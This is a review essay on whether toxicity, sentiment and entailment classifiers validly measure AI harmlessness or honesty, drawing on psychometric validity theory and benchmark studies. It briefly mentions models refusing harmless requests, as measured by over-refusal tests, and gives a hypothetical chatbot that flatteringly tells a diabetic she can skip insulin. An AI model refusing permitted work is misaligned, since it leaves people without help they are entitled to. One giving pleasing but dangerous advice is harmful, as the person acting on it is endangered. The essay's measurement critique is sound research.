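# Construct Validity of Toxicity, Sentiment and Entailment Classifiers Reused as AI Safety and Alignment Metrics

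## Toxicity, sentiment and entailment classifiers and their reuse as metrics

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, usually with a numerical score. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and newspapers use them to sort reader comments before a moderator reads them. Researchers also use them to evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots. They have a model write thousands of passages, run an existing classifier on them, and report the results as evidence of how toxic, biased or accurate the model is.

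A *repurposed classifier* is one that was trained to label one kind of text for one purpose and that other people now use to score something different. The *construct* is the concept these new users want to measure, once they have defined it explicitly. The *operationalisation* is their procedure for turning the construct into a number (labels, model, threshold, average). *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading that number as a measure of the construct. Researchers have reused three families of classifier in particular: toxicity classifiers from comment moderation, sentiment classifiers from the study of reviews and social media, and natural language inference (NLI) models, which label whether one sentence follows from another.

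### How people train a classifier

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) described how they built a classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They had 63 million comments and could pay people to read only a small fraction. They tested several versions of a question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" At least ten paid workers then judged each of about 116,000 comments. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level.

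Attacks are rare, which makes them hard to learn from. In a random sample, a majority of annotators found an attack in only 0.9% of comments, so Wulczyn and colleagues added comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked, where the share was 16.9%. Training means adjusting a statistical model until its output for each comment is close to the annotators' judgements. Their model took short runs of characters as its input. Later classifiers mostly start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. *TweetEval* (2020), a set of tests for classifying tweets, describes the usual method, which is to add one layer to such a model, with one output per label, and adjust all the parameters together on the labelled examples.

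The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 whose meaning depends on the training labels. If the labels record the majority verdict, the score estimates the probability that most annotators would call the comment an attack. If they record the share of annotators who objected, a score of 0.7 predicts that seven in ten would object. Neither version measures severity. More people would recognise a comment scored 0.9 as an attack than one scored 0.6, but it need not be nastier. The score also predicts the judgments of a particular group, in this case 4,053 crowd workers. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about them and conceded that these workers' idea of an attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's own community.

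### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A moderator needs a decision, so someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which a text counts as positive. A harmless comment above the threshold is a false positive, and an attack below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 because the two kinds of error were equally common there. At that threshold, the classifier caught 63% of real attacks (its sensitivity) and left 99.66% of harmless comments unflagged (its specificity).

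At those rates, in a set of 100,000 comments containing 900 attacks, the classifier catches about 567 attacks, misses about 333 and wrongly flags about 337 harmless comments. It flags 904 comments in all, almost exactly the number of attacks, but more than a third of the flagged comments are harmless.

The cancellation holds only for that mix of comments. If the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is applied to 100,000 texts containing 100 attacks, it catches 63 and wrongly flags about 340 other texts, so the estimated rate is about four times the true one. Only the prevalence, the true share of texts with the property, has changed. Prevalence is low in the output of a well-behaved language model.

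### What the three families were built to label

The standard question for rating toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". Raters labeled 1.8 million comments from online forums as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", and 8% of the comments counted as toxic. The definition is about keeping a discussion going, which is a sensible goal for moderating a comment section.

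Sentiment tools are older and more varied. Some, such as *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014), are word lists with a few rules. Ten people rated each of about 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from –4 to +4 for VADER, in which "okay" scores 0.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" –2.5. Hutto and Gilbert built it for social media, partly because they thought researchers were applying existing lists "with little regard for their actual suitability to the domain".

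Other classifiers learn from labelled sentences, and the meaning of the labels can change even when the sentences stay the same. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) started with 10,662 movie-review snippets that an earlier project had split evenly into positive and negative, based on the reviewer's overall intention. They had three readers rate how positive or negative the words seemed in each sentence and in every phrase inside it. By these ratings, many of the sentences could be considered neutral. A classifier trained on the new labels therefore learns to predict how readers perceive the words rather than what the reviewer meant.

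Tweets raise another ambiguity, because their overall tone can differ from the opinion they express of a topic. For *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2019), a competition in classifying tweets, at least five annotators labelled each tweet's overall tone and, separately, its opinion of a named topic. One example tweet complains that a Saturday without Leeds United doesn't feel normal. Its tone is weakly negative, but its opinion of Leeds United is highly positive, so a tool that returns only the tone would be wrong about the writer's opinion of the team.

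A sentiment classifier usually outputs three raw scores that sum to 1. In *ChatGPT in education* (2023), a study of worries about the chatbot on Twitter, one tweet scored 0.094 for negative, 0.536 for neutral and 0.370 for positive. The highest score determines the label, so the study labelled the tweet neutral, and the label does not reflect the sizeable positive score.

NLI data differ in that each example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed about 2,500 workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the same photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For a caption about two dogs running through a field, "There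 are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. This produced 570,000 pairs, with premises averaging about 14 words and hypotheses eight. Four more people checked about a tenth of the pairs, and individual labels matched the consensus 89% of the time, far better agreement than annotators reach on personal attacks.

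Two features of this set-up matter for later uses. The contradiction label assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. In the paper's example, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both refer to the same boat. Also, nobody checked whether the premises were true, because nobody looked at the photographs. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes a broader successor, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, which takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English. Its examples also relate one text to another rather than to facts about the world.

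### From classifier to metric

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for using a classifier to measure a language model. It used Perspective API, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service.

1. Collect prompts. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, drawn evenly from four bands of toxicity score, and cut each in half. The first half is the prompt.
2. Sample outputs. The model writes 25 continuations of every prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The kind of text changes at this step: the classifier learned from comments that people wrote to one another, and it now receives machine-written ends of sentences.
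3. Score each output. The question changes here. Raters had judged whether a comment would drive someone out of a conversation, and in this setting there is no conversation to leave.
4. Apply a threshold, in this case 0.5. The meaning of the label changes, because a forecast of how raters would react becomes a yes-or-no property of the text.
5. Summarise over outputs and prompts.
6. Make a claim about the model, for instance that it is prone to toxic language, or less so than a rival.

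*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the three common summaries of toxicity scores, where c(y) is the score of output y. Expected maximum toxicity is the largest c(y) among a prompt's 25 outputs, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one output for which c(y) ≥ 0.5. Toxic fraction is the share of all outputs with c(y) ≥ 0.5.

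The choice between them affects how toxic a model appears. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had a toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts, a score it could get even if only a small share of its outputs were toxic. If each output independently has a chance f of crossing the threshold, the probability that at least one of 25 outputs does so is 1 − (1 − f)^25, which reaches one half when f is only 2.7%. The same formula applies to false positives, so a model that never wrote anything toxic would still score 0.22 if the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of its outputs. These figures are only a guide to the size of the effect, because real prompts differ and errors cluster.

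Averaging can hide errors as well as magnify them. Rosenthal and colleagues distinguish classifying single tweets from estimating the share of each class in a collection, where they note that opposite errors can cancel out. A plausible average is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right. Gehman and colleagues compared their own judgements with Perspective's on 100 web documents and 100 outputs from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. Agreement was 88% on the web text and 80% on the machine text, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but the drop coincides with the change from web text to machine text. Gallegos and colleagues report that differences in output length and temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, can be enough to make the same metric give contradictory results on the same prompts.

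### What the metrics are supposed to stand for

Evaluators of AI assistants commonly judge answers by whether they are harmless, honest and helpful. An answer is harmless if it neither injures anyone nor helps someone else do so. It is honest if its statements match the information the model has, including how uncertain that information is, and do not mislead. It is helpful if it meets the need behind the request. Nobody can judge any of these from the wording alone, because harm depends on what happens when a person acts on the answer, honesty on what information the model had, and helpfulness on what the person wanted.

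Suppose someone with type 1 diabetes feels well and asks a chatbot whether she can skip her insulin for a week. It might answer, "What a lovely question! Do give yourself a break, you've earned it." Or it might answer, "No, you idiot. Skip your insulin and you could be dead by the weekend. Ring your damn doctor." The polite answer could kill her, while the rude one is sound advice. A good toxicity classifier should still score the rude answer higher, and a good sentiment classifier should mark the polite one as positive. Both results would be correct for the tasks the classifiers were built for, so improving accuracy on those tasks would not help identify the dangerous answer. An NLI model might identify it, but only if given a premise such as a leaflet telling patients never to stop their insulin.

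Amazon Web Services' documentation page *Toxicity* describes a tool that averages classifier scores over a model's outputs, by default using a classifier trained on online comments. In its worked example, the model continues a news story about an armed robbery, including a demand for money at gunpoint. The passage scores 0.0013 for toxicity and 0.00006 for threat. These scores are right as a measure of rudeness between commenters, but they would badly mislead anyone who read them as a measure of violent content. The page warns that the scores "may be biased or unreliable".

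Tone and harm overlap. A toxicity score comes fairly close to measuring harm when the harm lies in the words themselves, as with slurs or bullying.

### Why researchers reuse classifiers anyway

The obvious reason to reuse classifiers as metrics is the cost of human annotation. Gehman and colleagues' procedure produces 2.5 million continuations per model, so collecting ten human judgements on each would require 25 million judgements per model. A classifier can score the continuations quickly enough for developers to repeat the evaluation after every change, and it spares annotators from reading abusive text.

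Researchers also reuse classifiers so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. *GLaM* (2021) tested a new Google language model with the same prompts and Perspective API, "like the previous studies". Scores from a different classifier, even a much better one, would not have been comparable with the earlier results. Habit is probably another reason. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found 634 uses of automatic metrics. The papers gave no rationale for 76.9% of these uses, and for another 10.3% the rationale was that earlier work had done the same. In five cases, they cited a correlation with human judgement. Classifiers are a minority of the metrics surveyed, but there is no obvious reason to think that people choose them with more care.

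Practitioners seem to put validity and fit ahead of scalability when they choose instruments. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners who evaluate language-model systems for stereotyping, demeaning or erasing social groups. All 12 had rejected public instruments that did not meaningfully measure the intended concept or did not fit their own system. Scalability, the main advantage of a classifier, rarely determined their choice except in live monitoring, where a slow instrument is useless. No more than two participants used any one public instrument, and several had built their own.

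Harvey and colleagues interviewed only twelve people, and they suspect that those who agreed to talk had had more trouble than most. Still, the contrast with the conference papers makes sense, because a researcher publishing a comparison benefits from using the same metric as everyone else, while someone responsible for a product needs a measurement of that product. One participant said that after running a public instrument "you end up with a number" and then have to work out at what point it becomes a problem.

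## How to test whether a score measures the intended concept

A measure of harmfulness or honesty is harder to check than a spam filter, where someone can open the flagged messages and see whether they are spam. People disagree about what "harmful" and "honest" mean, and some of the information needed to judge them is not in the text. Psychologists faced the same difficulty when measuring anxiety and intelligence, and they developed most of the methods for dealing with it.

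### Validation without a criterion

Some tests have a *criterion*, an outside result that settles whether the test works. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block-handling test only needs to know whether the scores predict good work. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea of construct validity for tests where testers accept no available criterion as fully adequate.

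In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there is a rival explanation, which is that it measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The two explanations predict different correlations with other measures. An anxiety test should also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45 in the example), with loss of mental efficiency under electric shock (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). A test of ambition should correlate with career aims, and this one does not.

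Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of expected relations a *nomological network*. It links the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe, and the construct has no meaning beyond those links. A failed prediction does not by itself show whether the test fails to measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was badly run.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." By that standard, "Is Perspective API valid?" is a badly formed question. A toxicity score might support the inference that one model writes fewer insults than another, but not the inference that the first model is safer.

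Human judgements also need checking. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that disagrees with that rating may be no worse than the rating. They also accepted that a measure can become more accurate than the judgements it was first based on, as the thermometer did with the human sense of hot and cold. The thermometer was trusted because it gave consistent melting points and its readings eventually fitted a theory of heat. Toxicity scores have no comparable supporting results, so a human reference label (a person's judgement of the intended construct) is still the best available check, provided someone has also checked the labels.

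### From a concept to a number

People can't test whether a score measures a concept unless they agree on what the concept means. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince the second that a test works and the first that it doesn't.

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described four levels in 2001 that help to locate such disagreements. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this kind of measurement theory to AI in 2021, in work on fairness. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) credits them with showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets. Wallach and colleagues applied the four levels to AI evaluation in 2025, and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises the result.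 The *background concept* is the full range of meanings that people give a word. The *systematised concept* is the explicit definition that someone adopts for a particular purpose. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure built to fit that definition, and the *measurements* are the scores it produces.

For Jigsaw's moderation tools, the background concept covers everything people call toxic, from swearing to bullying. The systematised concept is Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which refers to comments likely to make people leave a discussion. The instrument includes everything from the question raters answer to the threshold applied to the score.

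Someone who reuses the classifier to measure harmlessness starts from a different background concept. They often skip the second level and use an instrument that other people built for a different definition.

Skipping the definition seems to be common. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring rule). According to Branford and Kraft, more than half of these rested on a contested definition or none, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence for their validity. They conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which is a stronger conclusion than the counts support. A benchmark can be valid before anyone has shown that it is, and a contested definition is much better than none, especially for harm, where any definition will be contested.

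### Comparing concepts and methods together

Researchers usually support a new metric by showing that it correlates with another measure of the same concept. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed that such a correlation can prove little by itself. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the score.

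A 1934 study of schoolchildren measured character traits by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The two measures of honesty correlated only 0.12. Classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated 0.74, almost as high as the reliability of each rating, meaning its consistency with itself (0.80 and 0.82). The children had apparently rated their overall impression of each classmate rather than the separate traits. A researcher who had only the ratings would have concluded that honest children tend to be courteous.

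A score has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* if it agrees less with measures of different constructs. Scores can also agree because they share a method of measurement, which is called a *method effect*. To distinguish agreement due to the construct from agreement due to the method, a researcher needs to measure at least two constructs with at least two methods and put every correlation in one table.

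Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a "danger classifier" measures how dangerous a chatbot's answers are. She collects 500 answers and has a panel of people rate each one for rudeness and, separately, for the danger to anyone who acts on it. Then she runs the danger classifier and an ordinary rudeness classifier on the same answers. She calculates the reliabilities, shown in brackets, by comparing two halves of the panel for the human ratings and two separately trained copies for each classifier. She needs two copies because a single copy normally gives the same text the same score every time.

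| | People: rudeness | People: danger | Classifier: rudeness | Classifier: danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: rudeness | (0.85) | | | |
| People: danger | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Classifier: rudeness | 0.70 | 0.15 | (0.95) | |
| Classifier: danger | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 | (0.93) |

The rudeness classifier does well. It correlates 0.70 with people's ratings of rudeness and only 0.15 with their ratings of danger.

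The danger classifier correlates 0.25 with people's ratings of danger. With 500 answers, a paper could truthfully report this as a significant correlation with human judgement. But the classifier correlates 0.60 with people's ratings of *rudeness*, so it tracks the wrong construct more closely than the right one, even though classifiers and human ratings are different methods of measurement. It also correlates 0.75 with the rudeness classifier, so in practice it is a second rudeness classifier. People's own ratings of rudeness and danger correlate only 0.20, so the two classifiers share something that those ratings do not, perhaps their training comments.

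If the danger classifier had measured danger, its correlation with rated danger would have been the highest unbracketed value in its row, and the two classifiers would have correlated with each other about as weakly as the two human ratings did.

Cronbach and Meehl's arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance in a danger score (the differences between scores) reflects danger. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. If the researcher defines danger as independent of rudeness, the score's 0.60 correlation with rudeness means that at least 0.60², or 36%, of its variance is irrelevant. Its 0.25 correlation with rated danger gives a tentative lower bound of 0.25², about 6%, for the relevant share. That share then lies between 6% and 64%, and only further measures would narrow the range.

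The panel's ratings could also be wrong. People without medical training may agree with one another about which medical answers look dangerous and still be mistaken, which would lower the 0.25 but would not explain the 0.60. Campbell and Fiske added a third possibility, that two measures fail to agree because the trait is not a single thing. Danger from bad medical advice may have little in common with danger from instructions for making a weapon.

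The correlations also depend on the choice of texts. If nearly all 500 answers are polite and safe, as they may well be when they come from a well-behaved model, the scores vary little and every correlation in the table shrinks. The choice of methods matters just as much. Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between very similar methods as reliability, and agreement between very different ones as validity. Two toxicity classifiers trained on the same comments are very similar methods, so their agreement is weak evidence that either one measures toxicity.

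A matrix can only show that a measure is distinct from the other concepts included in it. This one includes rudeness but not answer length or topic, so it can't show whether the danger classifier's scores depend on either of those.

### Missing content, irrelevant content and unequal scores

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick named the two main ways a score can go wrong. *Construct underrepresentation* means the measure leaves out part of the concept, and *construct-irrelevant variance* means something outside the concept affects the score. A toxicity score used to measure harmlessness can have both faults. It misses dangerous advice that is politely worded, and friendly swearing can raise it.

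Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support. In Messick's example, a test of subject knowledge requires a lot of reading, so poor readers' scores understate their knowledge. The reading requirement is useful if the purpose is to predict performance in a job that also requires reading. Similarly, swear words are relevant to a claim about civility but mostly irrelevant to one about danger.

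Irrelevant features do the most damage when they affect some groups more than others. *Measurement invariance* is the property that equal amounts of the construct get equal scores whatever the group, dialect or language. In symbols, for a score S, a construct C and a group G,

P(S | C = c, G = g) = P(S | C = c) for every c and g.

Among texts with the same level of the construct, the distribution of scores should not depend on the group. Groups may still have different average scores, since one set of texts may really be ruder than another. Researchers therefore have to compare texts that match on the construct, normally using human reference labels. If the annotators share the classifier's bias against a dialect, matching on their labels will hide that bias.

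Toxicity classifiers are well known to lack invariance across identity terms and dialects, meaning that they score equally toxic text differently depending on which groups it mentions or which dialect it uses. Comparing language models also requires invariance across the models themselves. Suppose two chatbots are equally rude, but one writes in a clipped, informal style that adds 0.1 to its toxicity scores. That chatbot will look worse on the leaderboard, and a larger sample will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

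### Where the theories disagree

Psychologists still argue about what validity is, and the argument affects what a user of a classifier has to show.

Messick thought that validity covers the consequences of using a score as well as its meaning, but not that every bad consequence makes a test invalid. When a website removes more comments from one group of users than from another, it has a validity problem if the classifier overscores that group's dialect, but a policy problem if the group posts more abuse. The American professional standards for testing also tie validity to use, defining it by the support for interpreting scores "for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this conflates whether a score means what people say it means with whether they should use it in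 a given way. For example, a toxicity score can measure rudeness reasonably well and still be a poor reason to release a chatbot.

In Michael Kane's more procedural approach, the user writes out the proposed interpretation and use of a score as an argument, states every inference and assumption, and then looks for evidence for each. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes Kane's warning that strong evidence for one part "does not compensate for weaknesses in other parts of the argument". A claim that one model is less toxic than another therefore needs separate evidence for each step, from the choice of prompts to the model's behaviour with real users. High classifier accuracy on forum comments supports only the step from text to score, and only for forum comments.

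Reynolds adds that the steps of an argument may not connect even when each has its own support. One study may test a base model on legal questions and another may test memos that lawyers have reviewed. Both concern "legal work", but the first result cannot serve as a premise for the second. The same mistake can occur with toxicity metrics. One study may show that a classifier detects abusive comments, and another that abuse drives people off a website, but the two together do not establish a finding about chatbots.

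An argument can also leave out a step that nobody thought to question. Kane illustrated his method with a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noticed that Kane's analysis never examined the total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Averaging harm scores has the same effect, so ninety-nine harmless answers can offset one that would kill somebody. Whether that is acceptable does not depend on the classifier's accuracy.

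Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) disagree most radically. In *The Concept of Validity*, they argue that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They consider correlations with other attributes irrelevant and think researchers should study how the attribute affects the score.

The example of honesty shows how much stricter the causal view is than Cronbach and Meehl's. Suppose two chatbots write the same false sentence, but one has the correct information and is misleading its user, while the other has the fact wrong. A classifier that takes only the sentence as input must give both the same score. Its scores might still correlate with honesty across a large collection if misleading answers tend to have a recognisable style, and Cronbach and Meehl would count that correlation as one piece of evidence for validity. On the causal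 view, the classifier is detecting the style, so it would fail on a dishonest answer written without it.

On the causal view, a classifier also fails to measure toxicity if no single attribute causes its scores. That would happen if "toxicity" is only a convenient word for several unrelated kinds of objection. The classifier could still predict how raters will vote, which may be all a moderator needs.

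The stricter demand is easier to meet with texts than with people. An experimenter can't raise a student's anxiety by a fixed amount, but she can rewrite an answer so that its advice becomes dangerous, keep the tone constant and check whether the score changes. She can also change the tone and keep the advice the same. Cronbach and Meehl included experimental interventions among their kinds of evidence, so the two camps would ask for much the same study here.

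Psychology itself sets a poor example. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers carry out the programme Cronbach and Meehl proposed, and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

### Testing 56 AI benchmarks against one another

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues made the largest attempt to apply Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety concepts such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by what the makers said each one measured. After dropping four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, they compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

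Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not. Many correlations for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection were close to zero or negative.

An analysis of individual answers supported the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted held-out answers twice, once assuming that each model has a single underlying ability for both benchmarks and once assuming a separate ability for each. Assuming separate abilities improved prediction by 0.012 for capability pairs with the same label and by 0.032 for safety pairs, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The difference between these gains is statistically clear, but both are small, and the rankings are more striking evidence.

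Discriminant validity was poor too. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

BBQ, a bias benchmark, may partly measure reasoning ability. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

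They also looked for method effects in the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each of those labels covered more than one scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers scored by another language model. A shared format (coefficient 0.275) predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (0.138). When they separated only the benchmarks scored by a language model from all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to –0.058.

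This is the same problem as the invented danger classifier's, on a larger scale, but the explanation is less certain. Models may really behave differently when they choose from a list than when they write freely, in which case part of the format effect is a difference in what the benchmarks measure. Even so, agreement between two metrics that use the same kind of automatic scorer should count as weaker evidence of validity.

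Some benchmarks passed, including tests of over-refusal, which detect models that turn down harmless requests. These tests ranked models in almost the reverse order of refusal tests, which fits their designers' aim of capturing a failure that refusal tests miss.

Desai and colleagues warn against treating weak agreement between measures as proof of bad construction, because a safety concept may have many dimensions. They compare it with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. I think this caution is right for a word like "safety", but it also makes a single metric harder to defend. If harmlessness consists of loosely related properties, a classifier that measures one of them cannot stand in for the rest.

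Scores can also correlate because large models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" standard methods extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size. Desai and colleagues did not remove any such general factor, so some of their correlations may reflect it. A validation study of a classifier can largely avoid this problem by comparing scores across texts instead of models, as in the invented matrix.

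### Questions to ask of a reused classifier

1. What did the user intend to measure? The answer should be a definition specific enough that two people could disagree with it, written down before anyone looks at the scores.

2. What was the classifier trained to predict? That means the question annotators answered, who they were and what kind of text they read. The name on the output is a poor guide.

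3. Does it agree with people on the new texts? The people have to judge the intended construct. If they repeat the original labelling task on chatbot answers, they test whether the classifier still works as a moderator's tool.

4. What irrelevant features move the score? Dialect, names, length and tone are obvious candidates, and an experimenter can change each of them while leaving the construct alone.

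5. What happens when someone optimises for it? Cronbach and Meehl discussed the same question for coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's thinking in school as well as the test score, the test is behaving as a measure of thinking should. If it improves only the test score, the test is a poor measure of that construct. A developer who trains a model to get a better score is coaching it, and needs a separate measure of the construct to find out which kind of improvement has taken place.

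## Perspective API as the standard measure of language-model toxicity

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, and it became the usual way to measure how toxic a language model is. Jigsaw will switch it off on 31 December 2026. A program sends the service a piece of text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, plus scores for insult, threat, profanity and a few other attributes on request. The service has always been free. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) put its peak load at 500 million requests a day.

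### A tool for comment sections

Perspective API grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The staff concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, so a website that removes it may end up with more people speaking. Human moderators could not read everything, but a classifier could at least sort the queue for them. Rieder and Skop (2021) reconstructed this history in *The fabrics of machine moderation* from interviews and Jigsaw's documentation.

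Jigsaw warned its customers against moderating entirely by machine, because Perspective would always make some mistakes, and against judging people's characters by attaching scores to their profiles, which it considered a threat to privacy. Evaluating a language model with Perspective comes close to doing both, because nobody reads most of the outputs and the average score is used to judge the model that wrote them.

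### The definition and the annotators' instructions

Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), co-written by one of Perspective's developers, gives the same definition.

The people who labelled the training comments worked from a looser definition. Rieder and Skop quote their instructions, which describe a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this wording replaces "and" with "or", so either condition was enough for a label.

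If two friends insult each other's football teams in a comment thread and both enjoy it, their comments are rude but nobody is going to leave, so they are not toxic by the published definition. An annotator following the instructions would still label them toxic. The annotator could also label as toxic a courteous comment that reveals the ending of a series to people who are halfway through it. The words "somewhat likely" lower the threshold further.

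Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate how many labels this affected. The number may be small, since most comments that drive people away are presumably also rude. But a paper that quotes the published definition describes a stricter standard than the one the classifier learned.

The crowd workers saw each comment without the conversation around it, so they had to guess how readers would react, and nobody checked whether anyone had left the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away. They cite a 2025 field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. This finding counts against the definition but doesn't refute it, because people may well stay to watch a quarrel between strangers while the person under attack, whom Jigsaw was worried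 about, stops posting.

Readers also differ in what they object to. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identified as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A single score for each comment can't reflect those differences.

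### RealToxicityPrompts and its metrics

RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 test by Gehman and colleagues, had models continue 100,000 half-sentences from the web. It used Perspective both to select the sentences and to score what the models wrote.

The three usual summaries can give very different values for the same scores. Suppose a model continues two prompts five times each. The continuations of the first prompt score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and those of the second score 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2.

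- *Expected Maximum Toxicity*, the average of each prompt's highest score, is 0.45 (halfway between 0.6 and 0.3).
- *Toxicity Probability*, the share of prompts with at least one continuation at or above 0.5, is 0.5.
- *Toxic Fraction*, the share of all continuations at or above 0.5, is 0.1.

A single continuation has produced a Toxicity Probability of one half. False flags add up in the same way. With 25 continuations per prompt and a false-flag rate of 1%, a harmless model has a Toxic Fraction of only 0.01, but its Toxicity Probability is about 0.22, because that share of prompts gets at least one false flag. A second model that writes something toxic 1% of the time and has the same false-flag rate gets a Toxicity Probability of about 0.40, so the harmless model scores more than half as high.

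When errors come from a word that the prompt makes likely, such as a place name that looks obscene, they are concentrated in a few prompts, and the 22% figure falls.

On prompts that Perspective rated non-toxic, the five models that Gehman and colleagues tested had Toxicity Probabilities between 0.44 and 0.60, with the lowest from a model set to write in the style of Wikipedia. If continuations were independent, this would mean that Perspective flagged between 2.3% and 3.6% of them, so a false-positive rate of even 1% would account for a good part of the result. Gehman and colleagues warned that Perspective might rely on swear words and similar cues, miss subtler hostility and flag harmless text.

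### HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark for testing models from different companies under the same conditions. It covered 30 models and 42 scenarios, and toxicity was one of its seven types of metric. Until then, evaluators had mostly measured toxicity on special datasets such as RealToxicityPrompts. Liang and colleagues argued that they should also measure it in ordinary uses of a model, such as answering questions and summarising news.

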